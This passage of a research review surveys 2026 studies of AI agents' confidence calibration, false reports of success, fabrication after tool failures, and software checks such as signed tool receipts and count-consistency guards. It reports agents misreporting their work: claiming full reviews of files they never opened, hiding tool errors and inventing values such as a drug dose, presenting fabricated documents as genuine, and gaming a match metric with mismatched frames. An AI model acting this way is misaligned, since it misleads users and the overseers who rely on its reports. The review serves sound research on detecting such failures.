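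All three models were far too confident about finished work. They distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though they knew less. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they go in the same direction for every model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewing agents become more confident when a patch looks plausible. In one failed repair, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair needed the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the patch, the reviewing agent judged the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance.

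Agents' confidence usually fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. Confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed, so the drop doesn't seem to reflect a growing awareness of trouble. Stopping every run in which the agent lost confidence would therefore also stop runs that would have succeeded.

Looking for bugs sometimes helped a great deal. One reviewer gave a patch an 85% chance of success, but the agent told to look for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would still leave out the field the patch was meant to add. The patch failed. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered confidence almost as much on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12), so it didn't help the model tell them apart. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad patches, as it should, but with so few tasks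 this could also be chance. Simple rescaling improved GPT's calibration more. Platt scaling, which uses tasks with known results to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual success, cut its ECE to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't help anyone find the bad patches, because it keeps the estimates in the same order.

Kaddour and colleagues let the estimating agents read the code and its history but not run anything, to keep them from seeing test results. Someone reading the warning program might easily miss that it goes off only at 50, but someone who set the count to 45 and waited would find out straight away. The study therefore measured how well models judge work by looking at it, not how well they would judge it by testing it.

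### Whose test did it pass?

*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) compares coding agents with and without the ability to run code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 63% of problems without running anything and 64% when it could run code freely. Between 81% and 100% of the repairs that failed the official tests had passed the agent's own checks.

That second figure is less bad than it sounds, because an agent normally keeps working until its checks pass, so the failures that remain will mostly be ones its checks missed. The one-point difference in success is better evidence that running code added little on these tasks, though the model tested is more than a year old.

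The agent chooses its own test, so its mistaken beliefs can go undetected. If it believes the warning should go off at 50, it will set the count to 50, see the warning arrive and report success. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes 45 failures on long computer tasks, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The agents weren't told how their work would be graded, so each had to invent its own standard. In one task, a design for a games console had to produce the right picture. One agent brought the measured difference to zero by comparing frame 60 from its own model of the console with frame 40 from the design. Both this agent and another that reached zero by fixing the remaining defect could report a perfect match, although only the fix had improved the design.

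Running the agent again may not expose the error either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that when a coding agent failed the same task five times, it misread the problem in the same way each time and wrote nearly identical patches. GPT-5 and Llama 4 also tended to fail silently on the same tasks, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence of success than it seems.

If misreading is the problem, it might help to ask the agent whether it has understood the request. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate their confidence in their next action and, separately, whether the request left something out. Half the tasks were deliberately vague. In a simulated household, the agents' F1 score for asking questions was 73% higher on average than when they gave a single confidence figure. A high F1 score here means an agent questions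 most of the vague requests and few of the clear ones. Separate ratings would help with "order more hinges", which doesn't say how many. They would help less with the warning, because the request was clear and the agent still got it wrong.

A check is more useful when its result doesn't depend on the agent's idea of what should happen. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports on agents that design mechanical parts. When an agent could declare a part finished without seeing measurements of its final shape, 22 of the 120 valid parts it declared finished were wrong (18.3%). In the two set-ups where it had seen the measurements, the rates were 4.0% and 4.5%. Many of the errors involved a wrong overall dimension, which a measurement reveals, so the gain may be smaller where the result is harder to measure.

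Business software often accepts a bad decision without returning an error. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in a company's management system through code. A wrong field name produced an error, but a poor decision or a breach of company policy did not. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job well.

### Comparing the claim with the record

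Some studies check what an agent actually changed after it says it has finished, rather than asking it for a confidence figure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this for 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. Such a check could reveal, for example, that an agent told a customer it had processed a refund when the database contained none.

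The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures, the agent falsely claimed success in its closing message. In the telecoms failures, the figure was only 3%. A plausible explanation is that the simulated telecoms customer could also check and change things, such as the settings on a phone, and so would soon have noticed a false claim. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one setting worked this way and it had only 15 false claims. Across the three settings, about 6% of all conversations ended with a false claim.

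GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen's written reasoning didn't prevent false claims, because it tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani also asked other models to find the false claims in the transcripts. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, apparently because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored 0.83.

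Newer models can do better. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot through code. The agents could look at the scene through cameras, revise their programs and try again before reporting success or failure. A hidden program checked the final result. Each agent made 75 attempts, three at each of 25 tasks.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
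|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Agent ran out of calls or time first | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Claims of success that were true | 54 of 57 | 36 of 49 | 30 of 41 |

When Astra claimed success, it was right about 95% of the time, compared with 73% for Opus 5 in either harness, partly because Astra failed less often. But when Astra failed and gave a verdict, the verdict was right in 14 of 17 cases, compared with about half for Opus 5. This is the best sign so far that a current agent can look at the results of its actions and recognise failure. However, the number of cases is small, and since Astra ran only in OpenAI's harness, the harness may explain some of its advantage.

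Agents often fail to say when they have left work unfinished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review every file in a folder. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. This rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 59%, and highest for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 96%.

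The agents had the information they needed to report accurately, because their own tool calls showed which files they had opened. All the material would also have fitted into the text each model could read at once. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. When agents had to share the work with other agents, they opened more files, but their reports on reviews that were still incomplete were no more honest. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because easier ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so their rates are probably well above those for ordinary work. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, but they didn't test this.

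The best figure for ordinary work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One user's database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and announced that they would now exist, but the same errors came back after a restart. The agent discovered only after the user complained that its code threw away every command, because each one began with a comment.

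A trial run would have exposed that mistake, but many others were already visible in the record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim and had it compare each report with the agent's actions up to that point. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to honest and dishonest reports, about 13 points more than when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. It did much better than the judges in Advani's study, though Yang's study used newer models and a different task. This result suggests that a current model can often catch a false report if someone directs it to the evidence. The agents that wrote the reports had the same evidence but evidently didn't use it.

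Agents' admissions of failure deserve more trust than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which examines agents that build other agents, found that the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or unfinished work. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had run.

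A company can also have software, rather than the agent, decide whether a task has succeeded. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes software that accepts a task as complete only after checking the state of the system itself. For the hinge warning, such software might set the count to 45 and wait for a message, but somebody still has to decide that 45 is the right count to try.

### Learning from how tasks end

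An agent that keeps overestimating its success might improve if it learned how its attempts turned out. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. At each step, the agent stated its confidence that it would eventually complete the task. Training used a version of the Brier score to reward the agent when its stated confidence was close to the outcome.

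The agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. Much of the drop came from the agent learning that it usually failed. About a fifth of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts ran much longer, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. It could have achieved an even lower ECE by reporting 5.7% confidence at every step.

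Training also made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the improvement was present from the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. But the agent didn't get better at noticing that a particular attempt was going wrong. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did help the agent notice when an attempt was failing, but only in the early steps.

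Much simpler signals also predicted the outcome. On recorded household attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.68 for the trained agent's confidence. An attempt that has reached step 40 will probably fail, however confident the agent is. In a simulated online shop, the trained confidence did slightly better than the formula, at 0.85 against 0.80. Step number and output length could therefore be useful to someone deciding when to step in. But the trained confidence also reflected something beyond these two measures, because some of its signal remained in every environment after Hathidara removed their effects.

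*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a record of its past results without changing its weights. After each task, the model states its confidence. The system then finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model had stated about the same confidence, and looks up how often it was right. The model reads some of this record and gives a new figure, and the system averages the two.

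The track record helps more when failure is harder to see. In ALFWorld, a finished attempt usually shows whether it failed, and models already judge success well without a track record. In AppWorld, where agents act through simulated apps for shopping, payments and calendars, a failed run can look successful. An agent might order groceries for the wrong day and still get a success code for every call. The AUROC of stated confidence in AppWorld averaged 0.72 across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the track record raised it to 0.86.

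The record worked only if something other than the model had graded the past attempts. A separate grader that was right 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. But when Zhang and colleagues let the model grade itself, the record worked less well than one with no grades, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes. If an agent wrote ten faulty stock warnings and recorded each as working because the program ran, its record would give it good reason to expect the eleventh to work too.

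## What do agents do when a tool returns bad data or nothing?

Suppose the manager asks for last quarter's hinge sales, and the database returns only half the rows. The agent adds them up correctly and reports a total that is far too low. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the error.

Researchers study these cases by breaking tools on purpose. They have found that agents report failure much more often when a tool returns an error than when it returns something that looks like an answer.

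### Half the rows, reported as all of them

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents real files and databases, a local web server, and 30 tasks that each needed two to seven tool calls. In each faulted run, they made one call go wrong in one of nine ways: a timeout, a network error, a locked database, denied permission, a login requirement, a missing file, a program that exits with an error, garbled output, or partial data returned as a success. Some faults cleared half the time when the agent tried again, and others never did. Every task had another route to the right answer.

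Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers against the known results. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result. The findings cover 2,100 faulted runs.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
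| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. The kind of fault mattered too:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
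| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data, about five times its overall rate. The true rates for partial data are probably higher, because in over a quarter of runs with the partial-data fault, the fault left the tool's output unchanged, for example when there was only one row to return.

In one run, the tool returned only half the rows. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the right answer was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for this, since $32,000 was the sum of the rows the agent had read. But the agent had no evidence that those were all the rows.

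Kaynar and colleagues call the process behind such errors "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data without questioning them or trying again and builds its answer on them. When the tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. Partial data never cause a visible failure, so all runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. When permission was refused or a login was missing, agents fabricated about equally often however many times they retried, so the overall difference does not establish that retrying makes agents honest.

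A further experiment gives better evidence that the returned data cause the fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues interfered with the same tool call in the same task but varied what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool denied access. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero when access was denied, while the smallest Llama model's rate barely changed.

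Agents also need a chance to notice that something is wrong. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped them from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when they were denied permission, but didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that thinks it has the whole table can follow this instruction and still report the wrong total.

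### Signalled and unsignalled failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts about fictional organisations, such as an account balance or the stock of a product. They made the models call a tool that never returned usable data, so the models had no way to find the right answer. Some failures were signalled by a reply with the status "error". Others were unsignalled, with the status "ok" but a value that was missing, unreadable or out of date. An inferentialist would expect the model to withhold a figure in every case, since it had nothing to back one up.

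An answer counted as dishonest if the model gave an unsupported value, or declined with a false excuse such as not being allowed to see balances. When the prompt told the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of its answers were dishonest, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
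| Server error (signalled) | 0.0% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 0.0% |
| Data that stop before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

Truncated data caused the fewest problems of the unsignalled failures in Sethi and colleagues' study, but partial data caused the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' study. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the data off before the one value the model needed, which left an obvious gap. Half a sales table leaves no such gap, because the model can still add up the rows it has.

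The 45.3% figure may also make the problem look worse than it is. Sethi and colleagues count repeating the tool's output as fabrication, so the figure would include an answer such as "The balance is [REDACTED]". That answer is poor, but unlike an invented balance of $4,182.30, it wouldn't mislead many people.

Sethi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under fewer conditions. Smaller models fabricated more often. In these three models, an instruction to rely on the tool's value raised fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. None of the nine popular agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined includes instructions for what the model should do if a tool fails. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers 24.67% of the time with the standard prompt from CrewAI, one of these frameworks.

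When the prompt required the model to write a line before answering that stated whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the data without giving it a way to report failure reduced them only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering.

The result is promising, but the test was favourable. The added instruction listed most of the faults the model would encounter, including redacted values and unreadable text. Every call failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. The study therefore doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data, or whether a model would write "FAILED" above a total based on half a table.

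### Noticing and concealing

Even when a tool returns a clear error message, an agent may answer without reporting the failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked 11 models to answer questions from a file, but disabled the tools for reading it, which then returned error messages. GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 62.5% and Kimi K2 in 97.5%.

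Differences between the tasks may explain why these rates are so far from the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found after a signalled failure. Many of Guo and colleagues' questions asked for an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. A model told to reply with a single letter can guess the letter but has no room to mention a broken tool. When they removed the format requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell by between 22 and 40 percentage points. Telling these models not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced the share, to between 25% and 50%.

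Some logs show that the agent had detected the problem. One agent looking for a drug dose recorded "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When Guo and colleagues asked for a document that didn't exist online, agents wrote one in 45% of runs on average, saved it under the requested name and presented it as genuine. GPT-5 also wrote such files but labelled them as synthetic, so its rate was zero. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes similar behaviour after explicit errors, where agents changed the user's request so they could report success.

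Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only a mismatch between the agent's report and what happened, not an intent to mislead. This behavior still differs from silent ingestion, because the agent that wrote "Dose found: None" left out something it had recorded itself, while the agent that added up half a table gave no sign of knowing that rows were missing. An agent can only disclose a problem it has noticed, which helps explain why the instruction to be honest reduced fabrication after a refused permission but not with partial data.

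### Answers written before the tool runs

Sometimes an agent reports a result although no tool has run at all. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found this in tests of 13 older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In the warehouse, it would happen like this:

1. The harness tells the model to write a line beginning "Action" when it wants to use a tool, and a line beginning "Final Answer" when it has finished.
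2. The model writes an action that looks up part 4471.
3. The harness doesn't stop the model there, so it goes on to write "Final Answer: there are 212 in stock".
4. The harness finds a final answer in the text and ends the task without running the lookup.

Among the proprietary models, 469 runs contained no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote its action and final answer together. Some models declined to give a result or left a placeholder, but a judge model classed 272 of the 469 answers as fabricated.

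Both the harness and the model affected these results. The harness could have stopped the model after the action or refused an answer that came before the result. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. Models also differed under the faulty harness. GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 10 of 200. Gurram's fabrication rates therefore apply to particular combinations of model and harness, and changing either one could change them greatly.

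Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, found that the interface also affects whether models call tools that don't exist. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, received prompts designed to provoke such calls. They made 34 such calls when the prompt described the available tools, but three when the interface restricted them to a fixed list. Larger models in the same family did little better than smaller ones.

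These results bear on whether the support for a claim comes from the model or from the loop. The same weights can produce "212 in stock" after a lookup in one harness and before it in another, but only the first answer is based on the warehouse record. So even if the model's words already refer to hinges, the evidence for a particular stock count depends on the whole loop working.

### Do newer models notice?

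AI companies have tested some of these failures on newer models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models often wrote out both a tool call and an invented result, as if a database had responded. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It scored 84.8% on prompts that called for a capability it didn't have, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on prompts that request an unavailable tool. OpenAI also ran the deception tests it introduced with GPT-5 on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

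A model can tell that a tool is missing by reading its list of tools, but a bad result from a tool that seems to work is much harder to recognise. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this by asking agents running newer models how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned a single number with a success code, but in the faulted runs it mishandled the request, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. Repeating the query gave the same wrong number.

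The three GPT-5.6 models tested reported a wrong count in between 59% and 89% of faulted runs, and seven open models did so in 74% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, although it got 98.6% right when nothing was broken. Nothing in the catalogue's reply revealed the fault, so these rates, though much higher than Kaynar and colleagues', don't show that the newer models were less careful.

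### What checking could we fairly expect?

A person who received one of those counts from a reliable catalogue would probably have reported it too. The answer would have been wrong, but trusting a false report can be reasonable, as with the stock record that missed the driver's twelve hinges. Such trust shouldn't count as dishonesty.

Such reports are common outside the laboratory. Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research databases. When they used a plausible but wrong name for a filter, ten databases ignored it and returned the unfiltered count, up to 691 times too large. Six of the 14 databases they could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, without warning.

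A truncated table would mislead a person as well, so an agent's mistake doesn't by itself show that it is worse than a human clerk. None of these studies made that comparison by giving people the same faulty tools. Still, it would have been fair to expect the agent that reported $32,000 "across all rows" to count the rows in the database and compare that number with the rows it had received. This takes one extra query, and a total depends on having every row.

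We can't expect an agent to verify every result this way. Extra checking is reasonable when the answer depends on the data being complete, when the result conflicts with something the agent already knows, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. In other cases, the agent can state its answer more cautiously. "The rows I received add up to $32,000" would have been true, and the manager could then have asked whether there were more.

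Whether an agent can notice an error also depends on what the tool returns. In another experiment, Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first call after the agent had written it, for instance from London to Manchester. When the altered call ran without errors, 71.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without interference. Agents rarely repeated the call with the right argument. Suppose the warehouse agent asks about part 4471 and the software fetches the record for 4417. A careful agent should catch the mismatch if the reply is "4417: 90", but not if the reply is just "90", because that doesn't show which part was looked up.

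Once an agent has been warned that a tool's result may be wrong, it can no longer reasonably trust that result. Dip and colleagues had the harness run a consistency check and tell the agent when a count had failed it. The open models still gave wrong counts in 70.1% of faulted runs, only slightly less than the 74.0% without a warning. They did take some notice of the warnings. After an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 in runs without faults, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so those answers at least disclosed the problem.

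When models received a warning and were allowed to say that the count "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%. Like the status line in Sethi and colleagues' study, this option gave the models an alternative to stating a number. It made no difference without evidence that something was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol responded much better to a warning than the open models did, giving wrong answers 11.3% of the time, while its sister model Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one.

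### Checking answers against tool output

Since agents often fail to act on a problem, developers can use software to compare the agents' answers with what the tools returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates a signed receipt for every tool call. The model can't forge a receipt, so a claim about a lookup that never ran has no matching receipt. The system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misreported counts. However, Basu had planted these errors, and real ones might be harder to detect.

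Receipts would catch the agent that reports 212 hinges before its lookup has run, but not the $32,000 total, which agrees with the rows that the tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar limit in their own monitor, which checks values against tool output, recalculates totals and uses a stronger model to detect problems. The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but with partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of the partial-data runs the monitor never intervened, because it became active only after an error had appeared.

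Crude matching can also block good answers. A monitor that Gurram tested blocked any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. Only about a quarter of the blocked answers were wrong, compared with over half of all the agent's answers. Some of the numbers it flagged were parts of dates or list numbering.

To expose a fault that leaves no trace in the result, the harness has to ask for more evidence. Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, does this by testing whether counts add up. If $N(A)$ is the number of records that meet condition $A$, then for any other condition $B$ that a record either meets or doesn't,

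$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a warehouse has 500 hinges, of which 212 are steel. The manager asks for the number of steel hinges, but the database fails to apply the "steel" filter and returns 500. The harness then queries the database for the number of hinges that aren't steel and gets 500 again. The two counts should add up to the total of 500, but they add up to 1,000, so at least one is wrong.

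If a count fails the test twice, SilentGuard withholds it instead of warning the agent. This reduced wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% for the open models and from 70.2% to 0.5% for the GPT-5.6 models, with no loss of accuracy when nothing was broken. Asking the GPT-5.6 models to run the same test themselves also prevented most wrong answers, but their accuracy with a working catalogue fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer even when the count was good.

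SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4% in the open models' faulted runs. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, these agents would answer 67% of questions with SilentGuard and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. A manager deciding whether to promise a customer 200 hinges would probably prefer the agents with SilentGuard.

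The test works only if the database's errors are inconsistent with each other. On six new kinds of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults produced wrong counts that still added up. The test also wouldn't reveal the driver's twelve missing hinges, because the database would still list 212 steel hinges and 288 others, which add up to 500.

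## Do models learn how an environment works by acting in it?

The agents that reported half a table as if it were the whole table didn't know how their tool could fail. More experience with it might have taught them. Suppose the manager installs a new stock program with no manual and no button labels. The agent could work out what each button does by pressing it and watching the stock figures. What it learned might remain only in the text of that session, or its developers might train it on many such sessions and so change its weights.

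### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, tests learning within a single session. At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Depending on the game, it can press one of a few keys, click a cell or undo its last move. The prompt states that the agent is playing a game and should win, but not which cells make up an object, what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a model gets little help from what it has read. Later levels combine rules that players can discover in earlier ones.

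An agent earns credit only for levels it completes, and loses credit for wasted moves. If a good human player needed $h$ actions and the agent needed $a$, the level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The testers stop an agent at about that point. So when every leading model scored under 1% in March, it was because they completed very few levels, not just because they were slow.

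The scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from the Foundation's paper; Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*; ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*; and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the figures are for games that the companies hadn't seen.

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
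|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a standard score of 79% for Fable 5.2, slightly below Faisal's figure. The 97.7% listed for Fable 5.2 on the results page is presumably an adapted score, since the other models' figures there match their adapted scores.

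In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. Neither set-up contains hints about the games, so an agent that completes them has found out how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it, without a rater deciding whether its theory was right. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and on average it used about half as many.

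### How the agents work out the rules

In the standard set-up, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand. In one game, it listed the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or shorten them. In another, it wrote "P" followed by the player's coordinates and the direction the player was facing.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it execute code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding a route, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what the game did next. Pezzulo and colleagues thought language models lacked this kind of learning.

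Zeng and colleagues built a harness around the same method, in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against everything observed so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way on the 25 public games, compared with 13% in the official harness. The comparison favors their harness, because they took every game on which Sol scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. But the weights were the same in both harnesses, so Sol could evidently learn much more from its own actions than its official score suggested.

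Memory may explain a large part of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to interpret the game again each time, and once the history grew too long, it lost the oldest moves as well. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on them.

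Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard set-up, its score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the reasoning setting labelled "none". Without the adapter, an agent has to decide which of its discoveries will matter several levels later and write them down, and even the best models do this imperfectly.

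### What the perfect score leaves open

A model that had practised on thousands of invented puzzle games would have less to discover in a new one, because it would already know what such games tend to contain. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one run, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't supplied it. The Foundation therefore designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to differ from the public ones. Practice might still explain some of Astra's speed, but Astra couldn't have learned from it what a particular key does in a game it has never seen.

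The games are also simpler than a warehouse, where a driver might remove twelve hinges while the agent is thinking. Nothing in the games changes except in response to the agent's moves, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the symbolic models that Astra builds but called their robustness the key question and expected problems with open-ended tasks.

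Success with a handcrafted harness can be narrow. With one built by researchers who had seen a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter isn't tailored to particular games, and the newer models' high scores across the private set make such narrowness less likely for them. But nobody has shown that a model that masters these games will learn an undocumented stock program equally well.

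### Constraints that the instruction leaves out

A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows there are hidden rules to find, but someone asked to clear a workbench might not expect any. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on such requests in simulated rooms described in text. The bench might have a mug on it, a 50 kg spool of cable too heavy for one agent, and a stain that needs a cloth. The agent has to notice for itself that it should find a cloth and ask another agent for help with the spool.

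In the study, agents succeeded 85–96% of the time when the instruction fully specified the action, but only 29–53% when success depended on something the instruction left out. The second range exaggerates the problem because it matches the results for only the hardest category, which requires agents to combine several skills. The results look different when broken down by category, including for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models in the study's 2026 update.

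| What the task requires | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Doing exactly what the instruction specifies | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Finding a tool that it doesn't mention | 89.9% | 80.0% |
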